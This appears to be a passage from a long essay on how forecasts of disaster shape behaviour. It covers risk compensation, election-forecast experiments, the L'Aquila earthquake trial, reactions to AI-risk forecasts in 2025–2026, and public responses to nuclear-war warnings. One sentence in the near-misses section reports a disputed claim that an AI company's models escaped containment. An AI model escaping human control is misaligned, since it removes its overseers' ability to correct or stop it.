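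Researchers disagreed mainly about the size of this effect. Peltzman concluded from trends in published death figures that extra deaths among pedestrians and others outside the car canceled out the lives saved inside it. Robertson (1977) challenged that conclusion in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) also studied changes over time. They found that drivers had become somewhat less careful, but that better engineering far outweighed this.

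Leonard Evans, a traffic safety researcher, uses a number, f, to describe how drivers react to safety measures. The actual cut in deaths is the cut engineers expected multiplied by (1 + f). When f is 0, people drive as before. When f is −0.3, an expected 10% cut shrinks to 7%. Peltzman's conclusion amounts to an f of −1, where the benefit disappears. Below −1, the measure increases deaths. Evans rejected the term "risk compensation" as too narrow because the reactions he found in the literature varied so much.

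Drivers with anti-lock brakes tended to follow other cars more closely, according to Econlib. When NASCAR made a head-and-neck restraint compulsory, serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but the number of accidents per race rose. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav estimated in 2003 that seat belt use saved lives inside cars without significantly increasing deaths among people outside them. Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of bicycle helmets in 2019 and found only two that clearly supported the idea that helmets make people ride more dangerously. Safety measures seem to make people only a little less careful, if at all, and rarely by enough to cancel the gain in safety.

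AI companies may resemble racing drivers more than commuters, because they are rewarded for being slightly faster than a rival. The companies also have less reason than racing drivers to hold back, since most of the people they could hurt are outsiders, like the pedestrians in Peltzman's study.

But a falsely reassuring forecast, unlike a seat belt, provides no protection to offset any carelessness it causes. Suppose a device makes each risky maneuver 40% less deadly, and drivers respond with 10% more risky maneuvers. Deaths still fall by 34%, because 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.66. If someone instead wrongly convinces drivers that the roads have become 40% safer, and they respond in the same way, deaths rise by 10%.

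If the reassurance is true, relaxing may be sensible, as it may have been for many of the Malawians who learned the real risk of catching HIV.

### When victory looks certain

Election forecasts allow a cleaner test, because a forecast can't make a candidate more popular the way a seat belt makes a car safer. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race, varying the size of the lead and how they described it. At the largest lead, some people read that the candidate who shared their views would get 55% of the vote, and others read that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning. Both figures described the same simulated polls, but people who saw the probability expected the candidate to get about 65% of the vote, compared with 56.5% among those who saw the vote share.

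About 93% of participants said they would vote, whichever forecast they had read. Since it costs nothing to say this, Westwood and colleagues ran a second experiment in which voting cost money. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and put them on teams for five rounds. Before each round, players saw their team's projected vote share and its chance of winning. They could then pay $1 to vote, and were told that voting would help their team. Each player gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't.

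Voting fell by about 3.4 percentage points when a team's chance of winning was 70% instead of 50%, and by 6.9 points when it was 90%. The projected vote share had no detectable effect. Westwood and colleagues also found no sign that being far ahead affected people differently from being far behind, as one would expect if complacency and despair both come from a feeling that the outcome is settled.

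The players weren't calculating precisely, though. Winning paid $4 more than losing, so a player who cared only about money should have paid $1 to vote only if the chance of casting the deciding vote was above 25%. The chance would be that high only in a very close race, but many people voted anyway. Players who were good with probabilities behaved much like those who weren't.

Forecasters gave Hillary Clinton between a 70% and a 99% chance of winning the presidency in 2016, and she lost Michigan by 0.2 percentage points. Westwood and colleagues think the forecasts may have kept enough of her supporters at home to matter. This is possible but unproven, because the game in their study left out party loyalty and a sense of duty, which also influence real voters. Turnout in some French overseas territories fell by 12 percentage points when people there could vote after exit polls had come out,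 but an exit poll leaves much less doubt about the result than a forecast does.

We may not know whether the forecasts that discourage voters are any good. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) discusses a paper in which Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Westwood argue that presidential elections are too rare to show which forecasters have skill. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are even harder to judge for the same reason.

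One result suggests that people don't fully believe reassuring numbers. In the first experiment, participants who had just read that a candidate had an 87% chance of winning put the chance at only 70%, on average. People who hear that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone may likewise think the risk is higher than that.

### L'Aquila

By early 2009, small tremors had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila for months. A laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was frightening residents with unproven earthquake predictions based on radon gas. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection department, sent a commission of experts to meet in the city on March 31. Rosen (2014) reports that Bertolaso, in a wiretapped phone call, described the meeting as a "media move" to calm the public.

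The experts did not conclude that the city was safe. According to minutes quoted in *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011), the geophysicist Enzo Boschi said a repeat of the great 1703 earthquake was unlikely in the short term but could not be ruled out. An earlier study of three other Italian areas had found that about 2% of medium-sized shocks during a series of tremors were followed by a major earthquake.

The reassurance came from Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, who told reporters before the meeting that there was "no danger" and that the tremors were a good sign because they were releasing energy. When a journalist suggested that everyone should have a glass of wine, he agreed. Two of the commission's scientists later told prosecutors that they strongly disagreed with his theory about the tremors.

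When Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, was growing up in L'Aquila, his father took the family outside to sleep in the car whenever the ground shook at night. On the evening of April 5, after a strong tremor, Vittorini and his wife discussed whether to do the same. He remembered the official assurances and persuaded his family to stay inside. The earthquake struck at 3:32 in the morning and killed his wife and nine-year-old daughter. In all, 309 people died in the city and nearby towns.

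Prosecutors argued that the reassurances had affected the behavior of at least 29 residents, according to Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake*. In October 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter. The charge was that they had assessed and explained the risk badly, but many people abroad thought the court was punishing the scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. Appeal judges acquitted the six in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence. The judges called the reasoning behind the convictions "uncertain and fallacious," according to Cartlidge's *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (2015). In November 2015, Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals and De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015). Bertolaso was acquitted in a separate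 trial in 2016.

This is the clearest case of a reassuring forecast leading to deaths, but the evidence for it is testimony from bereaved people after the disaster. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that the scientists' lawyers argued on appeal that nobody had proved a clear causal link. Some victims might have stayed indoors anyway. Vittorini's account is more persuasive than most because he gave up a specific habit that would have saved his family.

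A 2% risk was probably too small to justify evacuating the whole city, since 98 out of 100 such evacuations would be false alarms, but it was easily large enough to justify spending a night in the car. De Bernardinis mistakenly treated a small risk as no risk, which made even the simplest precaution seem pointless.

### Near misses

People can also draw reassurance from experience. A near miss is an event that could easily have been a disaster but, by luck, wasn't. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, argue that near misses can make people underestimate a danger. Someone whose house survived three hurricanes because each turned away at the last moment may decide not to worry about a fourth.

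How a near miss affects people's caution depends on how they interpret it. In one of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, people who read about an earlier near miss that did no harm were less likely to protect themselves from a hurricane than people who read nothing about the past or people whose near miss came with a vivid reminder of the damage it could have done. Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* quotes the researchers' explanation that people become less careful when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. People who see it as a disaster that almost occurred tend to become more careful.

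Much of this research used hypothetical storms, and the behavior of real evacuees has been less consistent. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, describes a study of Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996 and hit North Carolina. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, researchers found no sign that South Carolinians had stopped listening to warnings.

AI incidents can be read in the same two ways. In 2026, OpenAI announced that its products had caused a "cyber incident," and some people concluded that its models had escaped containment. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, recommend an article that rejects this interpretation. If the incident was a near miss, people shouldn't be reassured that nobody died, but if it was never close to a catastrophe, it is little evidence about the risk of one. People have to work out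 how much of the good outcome was luck before they can learn the right lesson.

### Reassuring forecasts about AI

People give low forecasts of AI catastrophe for very different reasons. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is about one chance in 260, a risk that would be unacceptable for almost anything else. Yann LeCun, whose estimate is far lower, thinks language models are too limited to lead to AGI. Siegler (2026), in *AI's "No Fate" Future*, points out that this belief gives LeCun a bias of his own, but he could still be right.

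In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor make a reassuring forecast without giving a probability. They compare AI to electricity, which transformed society over decades. They expect AI to spread slowly because companies, professions and laws change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That would give people time to keep AI under control with familiar methods such as testing, audits and limits on what a system can do by itself. They still want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and they oppose confining powerful AI to a few trusted organizations, partly because that would concentrate power.

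Like the prediction about the boxer Hegesarchus, their forecast depends on people continuing to guard against harm. It could also fail if AI became dangerous before it was widely adopted. That could happen because a company can use AI to do AI research without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt it.

### August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. The company's chief executive had raised expectations very high, and many users were disappointed. Two days later, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong," according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and "effectively proven wrong."

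Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints Sacks's argument in full and endorses it. Sacks wrote that doomers had predicted the leading AI would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become godlike. Instead, he said, five American companies had models of similar ability and kept overtaking one another, and the models still needed people to set their goals and check their work. He added that all this could change.

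He had reasonable evidence that no AI had begun to pull far ahead of its rivals by August 2025. But that did not show that none ever would, and it had little to do with whether anyone could control a much more capable system. Close competition might make a catastrophe more likely by leaving each company less time for testing. Krishnan's claim was sound if "imminent" meant within a few months, but one disappointing product could not rule out AGI within a few years.

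Progress over the next year suggested that GPT-5 had not been a sign of a slowdown. METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI can do, had found that GPT-5 could complete software tasks with 80% success only if they took a skilled person less than half an hour. By May 2026, an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours. By September, according to Siegler, the worry was about AI that improves itself, the possibility Sacks had thought was fading. Sacks's point about competition has held up better, since several companies still have models of similar ability.

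Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* warned at the time that policymakers would now see less urgency in preparing for transformative AI. It's hard to find a policy that changed for this reason. Trump had revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety in January 2025, and the White House had published its AI Action Plan on July 23, more than two weeks before Sacks's post. Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws in December, but Republicans in Congress had already tried to block such laws in the spring, before GPT-5 came out. The administration wanted light regulation both before and after the reassuring declarations, so they look more like a justification for the policy than a cause of it. They also didn't stop California's governor from signing a law on the safety of advanced AI in September 2025.

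The declarations did not make prominent safety advocates relax either. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with 20 people who study AI safety or campaign for it. Most of those asked about timelines now expected dangerous AI slightly later than they had a year before. Jeffrey Ladish was glad of the extra time, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought that even if AGI were 30 years away, a lot of people should be working on it now. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the well-known forecast "AI 2027," thought policy was getting worse and called the White House posts "deranged and/or dishonest." But these were some of the movement's most committed members, so the interviews would have missed people such as a student who had been thinking of joining the field and lost interest after GPT-5.

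### "The whole thing is a hoax"

Trump tried to reassure the public in September 2026, when AI company insiders were warning of extinction and several chief executives wanted to slow down. On September 13, he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* (Hagstrom, 2026) reports his prediction that AI would do "more good than bad." On September 14, he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference, and told the audience over the speaker that AI would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax."

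Huang was more careful. *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he praised Jacob Coxon's courage and said companies should pause or slow their work if they felt out of control. He also dismissed predictions of the end of the world as "not grounded in science." Nvidia earns enormous sums from chips for advanced AI, so his reassurance deserves some suspicion.

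ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that Trump then described himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and blamed a "SICK conspiracy" for efforts to limit it. A week later he was still mocking the warnings, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). But Raw Story's *Trump baffles with 'tremendous' claim after existential warning about AI* (2026) reports that on September 29, after meeting AI executives, he called for "tremendous self-regulation." Self-regulation leaves the companies in charge of their own safety, but calling for it seems inconsistent with calling AI risks a hoax.

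Siegler thinks Trump's phone call made people more afraid, though he offers no data. The call plausibly calmed few people. People in L'Aquila heard from a safety official who claimed to speak for scientists, and they had no obvious reason to doubt him. Trump, however, was contradicting the heads of AI companies, whom people would normally expect to call their own products safe.

All this evidence of complacency is indirect when applied to AI. The experiments measured how people respond to elections and imaginary hurricanes, and we can't know what would have happened in August 2025 without Sacks's post. Researchers could test the effect directly by showing some AI engineers a low forecast of catastrophe and others a high one, then comparing how often each group decides that a model needs more safety testing before release. The test would still leave out the pressure of a real deadline, which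 might matter more than the forecast.

### Is it better to be reassured?

Some skeptics think people should hear less about extinction because such talk distracts from the harm AI is already doing. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) finds it suspicious that executives warned of the apocalypse just as opposition to data centers was growing across party lines. Bender and colleagues call the evidence for doom scenarios thin or even nonexistent. Their reading list is meant to calm anxious friends and relatives, but it also includes books on resisting AI companies. Someone who takes their advice might worry less about extinction and campaign harder against surveillance or data centers.

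In experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about it, but no less worried about the immediate harms. This weakens the skeptics' case about the public. The case may still hold for legislators, who have limited hearing time to divide between the two subjects.

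A low forecast can also prevent harmful rules. If the danger is tiny, a strict licensing system might do more harm than good by protecting large companies from competition or delaying useful medicines. Sacks thought the most likely bad outcome was an alliance of corporate and state power that used AI for censorship. To someone with that fear, an exaggerated forecast of catastrophe is dangerous because governments could use it to justify taking control.

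The usual reply is that even a 1% risk is enormous. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million deaths on average, before counting anyone not yet born. A safety project that added 0.1 to the log-odds of survival would cut the risk from 1% to about 0.9%. That would save roughly eight million lives on average, making the project one of the most valuable things anyone could do.

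This reply gets weaker as the risk gets smaller, because side effects matter more. Suppose the true risk is 0.01%, and a treaty would remove it but raise the chance of an equally bad catastrophe, such as a permanent world dictatorship, by 0.02 percentage points. The treaty would then do more harm than good. Nobody can estimate either number that precisely, so at very low risks the decision may depend on guesses about side effects.

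How much people must give up for a precaution also matters, as it did in L'Aquila. A few more weeks of safety tests before a company releases a model are a small sacrifice compared with the harm a catastrophe would do, even at the superforecasters' 0.38%. A permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence needs a stronger case, because it would mean giving up whatever good superintelligence might have done. A superforecaster and a much more worried safety researcher could therefore agree about the tests but disagree about the ban.

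## What did forecasts of nuclear war do to the people who heard them?

Nuclear war offers the longest record of how people respond to forecasts of catastrophe. Eminent scientists began warning the public in 1945 that a new technology could destroy civilization, and researchers later studied how people felt, what they did and how much money they saved. The parallel with AI is imperfect because nobody doubted after Hiroshima that atomic bombs worked, and only governments could build them.

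### The atomic scientists' campaign

In January 1946, Collier's magazine published "I'm a Frightened Man" by Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. Urey told readers that he was writing to frighten them too. He and many other project scientists wanted civilians rather than the army to run American atomic research, and they wanted an international authority to control such research worldwide. They lobbied Congress, gave talks around the country and published a popular book, *One World or None*, in which the physicist Philip Morrison described what a single bomb would do to Manhattan.

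Forecasters of nuclear war meant to frighten people. Eugene Rabinowitch, co-founder of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said the magazine's purpose was to preserve civilization "by scaring men into rationality," according to Salon's *The Doomsday Clock is an imperfect metaphor* (2023).

The scientists got the first thing they wanted in August 1946, when Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission. But by the end of that year the American proposal for international control had stalled at the United Nations, partly because the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first.

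The historian Paul Boyer, in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), judged that the fear scientists had stirred up about the bomb ended up serving other people's goals. The scientists had told Americans that the bomb was terrifying and that international control was the answer. When international control failed, Americans were still terrified, and many came to believe instead that the United States should stay ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons and fight communism everywhere.

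Boyer can't show that a calmer campaign would have led to a smaller arms race. The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948 and tested its own bomb in 1949, and either event would have alarmed Americans who had never heard of Urey. But he is right that people who fear a weapon may decide to build more of it rather than ban it. Someone convinced that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful could likewise decide that their own country should build it first.

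Others have blamed fear for later weapons spending. The psychologist Steven Pinker writes that fears of a "missile gap," a Soviet lead that did not exist, set off the arms race of the 1960s. Mueller (2018), a political scientist, estimates that the United States spent $5 trillion to $10 trillion maintaining its arsenal during the Cold War, and blames an obsession with nuclear weapons. Both complaints are mainly about fear of the Soviet Union, whereas Rabinowitch and his colleagues wanted people to fear the weapons, whoever owned them.

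### The Doomsday Clock

The scientists' most lasting warning is the Doomsday Clock, which first appeared on the cover of the Bulletin's June 1947 issue. Midnight stands for global catastrophe. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, was married to a Manhattan Project physicist and wanted to suggest that little time was left to control atomic weapons. She put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because "it looked good to my eye," according to *The Doomsday Clockwork* (2017) by Kennette Benedict, who ran the Bulletin from 2005 to 2015.

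Until he died in 1973, Rabinowitch decided by himself when to move the hands, after talking to scientists and officials in many countries. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board now decides. UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained* describes the board as 18 experts in fields such as diplomacy, nuclear science and military history, who meet twice a year and consult a second board that includes Nobel laureates. The Science and Security Board doesn't use a formula. The reasons in the table come mostly from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*.

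| Year | Time to midnight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | The artist's choice |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | Both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Treaty ending American and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | US–Soviet talks had almost stopped |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War and deep cuts in long-range weapons |
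| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korean nuclear test; climate change considered for the first time |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear tensions and slow progress on climate change |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | War in Ukraine |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Great-power rivalry and the collapse of international cooperation |

On January 27, 2026, the board announced the current setting of 85 seconds to midnight, the closest so far. AI is one of many reasons for it. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), the board worries that armed forces will rely too heavily on AI when deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, that people will use it to design new pathogens, and that it will spread disinformation, making every other threat harder to deal with. The board does not discuss AI escaping human control, the danger behind most high p(doom) estimates. The Clock is therefore not a p(doom),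 and an AI researcher who expects extinction by 2030 could agree with its setting, as could one who dismisses the idea.

Benedict says the Clock isn't a forecast. She compares the board to a doctor who looks at test results and tells a patient what could happen without treatment. That makes the Clock closer to a conditional forecast of what will happen if leaders don't act. The Bulletin has not always been so careful. When hydrogen bombs arrived in 1953, it announced that "only a few more swings of the pendulum" would bring midnight for Western civilization, and in the years before 2017 the board called the probability of global catastrophe "very high."

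### Does the Clock mean anything, and does it breed fatalism?

Pinker has called the Clock a political stunt, pointing out that it was set further from midnight in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, than in the much calmer 2007. The hands stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the crisis, although President Kennedy later said the odds of all-out war had been between one in three and even at the crisis's peak, as UnHerd recounts. Benedict answers that too little was known at the time to justify moving the hands, and that the crisis soon led to a telephone line between the US and Soviet governments and a test ban treaty. Rabinowitch had also said the Clock was meant to reflect lasting changes in the danger, not every rise and fall in international tension.

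This is a fair defense of leaving the hands alone during a crisis of less than two weeks, but it also means that people learn very little from the Clock about the days when they are most likely to die. Nobody has defined what a minute stands for, so nobody can check whether 85 seconds is right. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* criticizes this "faux precision." In 2025, the board moved the hands by one second and asked the public to take this as a sign of extreme danger.

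Pinker also objects to doomsday warnings in general. He told the New Statesman in 2018 that there is probably a best amount of pessimism and that journalism tends to exceed it. He named two dangers, fatalism and radicalism, the latter being the belief that institutions are so broken that people might as well tear them down. In an essay from the same period, he asks why anyone who thinks humanity is finished would give up fossil fuels or argue with a government about its nuclear weapons.

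His main evidence is a 2013 survey that Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley ran in four English-speaking countries. Most of the people who thought that our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looks grim, so we should concentrate on looking after ourselves and the people we love. But about half of all respondents agreed with that statement, so the pessimists may not have differed much from everyone else. Nearly 80% of all respondents also agreed that people need to transform their worldview and way of life to create a better future, so many must have agreed with both statements. The survey is poor evidence that pessimism makes people give up, and it did not ask about the Clock.

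Eric Chivian replied to Pinker in a comment on the Bulletin's website (Chivian, 2018). He co-founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Much of his reply was an attack on Pinker's expertise, but he also argued that people who don't recognize a danger will never find the means or the will to prevent it. That is true, but it doesn't answer Pinker, who agrees that nuclear war and climate change are real dangers. They disagree about whether people who already know about a danger do more or less about it when they are repeatedly told how bad it is.

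Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a narrower criticism in 2016: combining so many threats in one clock could paralyze people, who do better with smaller problems that they can solve one at a time. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) does recommend specific steps, including that Washington and Moscow resume talks on limiting their arsenals and that the major powers discuss rules for military AI. Most of these steps are for national leaders to take. Benedict advises everyone else to learn about the dangers, talk about them and write to their representatives.

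There seems to be no experiment comparing people who were shown the Doomsday Clock with people who weren't. The philosopher Émile Torres, who defends the Clock, concedes in Salon that it hasn't inspired large protests, though some political leaders take it seriously. According to the Clock's 2026 statement, the major powers ignored the previous year's warning.

Benedict thinks warnings had more influence in the past. Asked why people should still be afraid after 70 years without a nuclear war, she replied that there had been no war because leaders had heeded warnings and negotiated. Pinker mocks a similar claim about the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail when the year 2000 began. Programmers took credit for averting disaster, but countries that had barely prepared had no problems either. No such comparison is possible for nuclear war, because there was only one Cold War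 and we can't observe how it would have gone without the warnings.

### C. P. Snow's certainty

In December 1960, the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow made a forecast that was much easier to check. He told an audience of American scientists that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years at most, and he called this a certainty. He reasoned statistically that if enough countries made enough bombs, accident, folly or madness would set some of them off.

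No nuclear bomb exploded in war or by accident in the 1960s. But Snow was describing what would happen if there was no agreement on nuclear tests, the arms race accelerated and more countries joined it. China tested a bomb in 1964, well within the six years he had allowed, and the American and Soviet arsenals kept growing. However, the superpowers agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, and fewer countries built bombs than he had feared, so his condition arguably never fully came true. Still, the partial ban fell far short of the restriction he wanted, because it left both sides free to test underground and build thousands more warheads. It's hard to believe that it prevented a disaster that would otherwise have been certain.

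His forecast was extreme, since a 99% chance of an explosion within ten years implies a risk of about 37% every year. A risk of 5% a year would have been frightening enough, and would have left a 60% chance of a decade without an explosion. Going 80 years without nuclear war doesn't prove that the risk was negligible. At 1% a year, the chance of getting through 80 years safely would be about 45%, although at 5% it would be under 2%.

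Snow's argument depended on disaster being certain without an arms agreement. He admitted that an agreement would carry risks, since the other side might cheat, but thought that no sane person would hesitate between a risk and a certainty. If the chance of disaster without an agreement had been 40%, people would have had to ask how dangerous the agreement was, though they might still have chosen it. By saying "certainty," he made that comparison look unnecessary. People do the same when they defend a desperate gamble by saying that everyone will die otherwise.

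### Why most people did so little

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 75 survivors of Hiroshima in 1962. Many of them said that soon after the explosion they had stopped feeling anything, even though they could see people around them dying in terrible ways. Lifton called this "psychic closing-off," and used "psychic numbing" for the longer-lasting form. He thought that it protected people from being overwhelmed, but could harm them if it continued for years.

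Lifton later applied the idea to people who had never been near a nuclear explosion. In *Indefensible Weapons* (1982), written with Richard Falk, he argued that the public was numb to a threat too large to take in, and that this numbness let people carry on with their lives and governments keep building weapons. This resembles what health researchers call fear control, in which a frightened person deals with the fear instead of the danger.

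The claim that the threat of nuclear war numbed the general public is much weaker than the claim that Hiroshima's survivors were numbed. The survivors told Lifton that their feelings had shut down, whereas an American who said he rarely thought about nuclear war might have been suppressing terror or might have been occupied with everyday concerns. If researchers count calm people as numb and anxious people as not yet numb, no survey result can prove the theory wrong.

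The Buddhist scholar Joanna Macy also believed that people became passive because they were suppressing their despair, and that expressing it would free them to act. From the late 1970s, she ran workshops in which people told one another about their grief and dread over nuclear weapons and the environment, and then planned what to do. Her book *Despair and Personal Power in the Nuclear Age* (1983) explained how to lead them. Many participants said the workshops helped. But people who sign up for such workshops are already unusually concerned, and there is little evidence from controlled studies that the workshops made anyone more active.

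Susan Fiske, a social psychologist, reviewed the survey evidence in American Psychologist in 1987. The typical American thought nuclear war was not very likely, but did not expect to survive one. When people pictured it, they tended to think of ruined buildings rather than the burned and dying people whom survivors of Hiroshima remembered. Most said they seldom worried about nuclear war. Most supported a freeze on nuclear weapons but did nothing to help bring one about, such as writing a letter.

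People who believed they would probably die in a nuclear war could still have rational reasons not to act, because they also thought that war was unlikely and that they could do little to prevent it. Surveys in 1946, at the height of the atomic scientists' campaign, had already found many people who saw a real danger of atomic attack but weren't very worried, often because they thought it was a matter for the authorities. Such beliefs can explain inaction without assuming any hidden terror. The few who became activists worried more and were more likely to believe that ordinary citizens could influence what governments did.

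In a 1983 study, *The Threat of Nuclear War*, Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared antinuclear activists, who tried to prevent a war, with survivalists, who prepared to live through one, for example by storing food. Activism was associated with the beliefs that people could prevent nuclear war and that citizens shared responsibility for doing so, while survivalism was associated with the belief that people could survive it.

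Two equally frightened people might therefore respond differently, one by joining a march and the other by digging a shelter. A forecast that makes war seem more likely, without changing anyone's mind about whether it can be prevented, would probably lead more people to do each of these things. It would probably also lead more people to do nothing, because they think war can be neither prevented nor survived. Tyler and McGraw asked about beliefs and behavior at about the same time, so the behavior may have led to the beliefs. For example, someone who joins a peace group for the company may later come to believe that peace groups work.

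The survivalists are also a reason to interpret Pinker's survey cautiously. People who look after themselves and their families because the future looks grim aren't necessarily giving up. They may be working hard, even though that work does nothing to prevent the war.

### A hundred million viewers

On November 20, 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the survivors' slow deaths from radiation in nearby Lawrence, Kansas. About 100 million Americans watched. Peace groups hoped it would win them supporters, and conservatives feared it would turn the public against nuclear deterrence. Immediately afterward, ABC showed an interview with Secretary of State George Shultz, who defended the administration's policies, and a panel discussion that included Henry Kissinger and Carl Sagan.

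Several groups of researchers treated the broadcast as a natural experiment and surveyed people before and after it. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University found so little change in opinion that they put "unexpected results" in their title. Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak found that the film affected how people thought about nuclear war, including what they expected survival to be like. The studies suggest that the film made people think about nuclear war but did less to change their views on what the government should do.

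The most likely reason is that viewers already believed nuclear war would be horrible. They disagreed about how to avoid it, and the film showed the aftermath of an attack without taking sides on whether a freeze or a stronger arsenal would have prevented it.

The studies could also have missed some of the film's effects. Newspapers had discussed the film for weeks, so people surveyed beforehand had already heard a good deal about it. Those who chose to watch probably differed from those who didn't. Viewers also heard from a cabinet secretary and a panel of experts before most researchers could reach them, which may have undone some of the film's effect.

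President Ronald Reagan watched the television film *The Day After* at Camp David in October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed." He concluded that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), counts the film among several events that autumn that led him to seek better relations with Moscow. The others included a briefing on American nuclear war plans and a NATO exercise, Able Archer, that apparently alarmed Soviet leaders. Because these events happened within a few weeks of each other, nobody can say how much the film contributed. Still, a forecast that has little effect on most people could matter a great deal if it influences someone as powerful as a president.

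### Why save for a future that may not come?

The economist Joel Slemrod looked at whether fear of nuclear war made people save less. If there is a 2% chance each year of a war that would kill you or make your savings worthless, the chance that you can still enjoy your money in 30 years is 0.98^30, or about 55%. Saving for retirement is then much less worthwhile than it would be without that risk, and you might as well spend more now.

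In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), Slemrod compared the postwar American saving rate with the Doomsday Clock, which he used as a measure of how threatened people felt. He found that Americans saved less when the clock was set closer to midnight, after adjusting for other influences on saving.

The Clock is an odd measure of public fear. It recorded the opinion of one editor, and later of a committee, and most Americans could not have said what time it showed. It had moved only 11 times by 1984, so the calculation relied on few changes, however many years of data it covered. Saving also responds to inflation, taxes, pensions and house prices, any of which could rise or fall with the Clock by coincidence. Between 1991 and 2007, for example, the Clock went from 17 minutes before midnight to 5, and the American household saving rate fell by more than half. That fits Slemrod's theory,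 but economists usually attribute the fall to rising share and house prices and easier credit. Over the next decade, the Clock moved still closer to midnight, but people saved more.

Slemrod's second study, in 1990, compared about 20 rich countries using polls instead of the Clock. The polls asked people how likely they thought a world war was within ten years. In countries where the share of people who thought it likely was 10 percentage points higher, the private saving rate was about 4 percentage points lower.

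That effect is too large to take at face value. If only the additional 10% of people had changed their behavior, and they earned average incomes, each would have had to cut their saving by an amount equal to about 40% of their income, and few people save that much. Other differences between the countries are a more likely explanation than fear having spread more widely than the poll question showed. Japan, for example, had a high saving rate for many reasons besides confidence in peace. With only 20 countries, Slemrod could not adjust for all such differences.

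Bruce Russett and Slemrod then studied individuals. In a 1990 survey, as the Cold War was ending, Americans who had become less worried about nuclear war were more likely to report that they were saving more. This evidence bears more directly on the theory, but it depends on people remembering how worried they used to be. Other changes in their lives could also explain the link, since someone who has just been promoted may feel better about both their finances and the chances of peace.

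Together, the three studies make it plausible that fear of nuclear war reduced saving somewhat, but they don't establish by how much. In theory, people who fear a disaster that would leave nothing to buy and nobody to buy it should save less, but people who expect to survive a war, as Tyler and McGraw's survivalists did, have a reason to save more.

### The freeze

The record so far suggests that nuclear warnings left most people occasionally worried but inactive. Yet in the early 1980s they also helped produce one of the largest protest movements in American history. In 1980, Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Voters could understand the proposal in one sentence and vote for it in local referendums, and it did not require trusting the Russians to disarm first.

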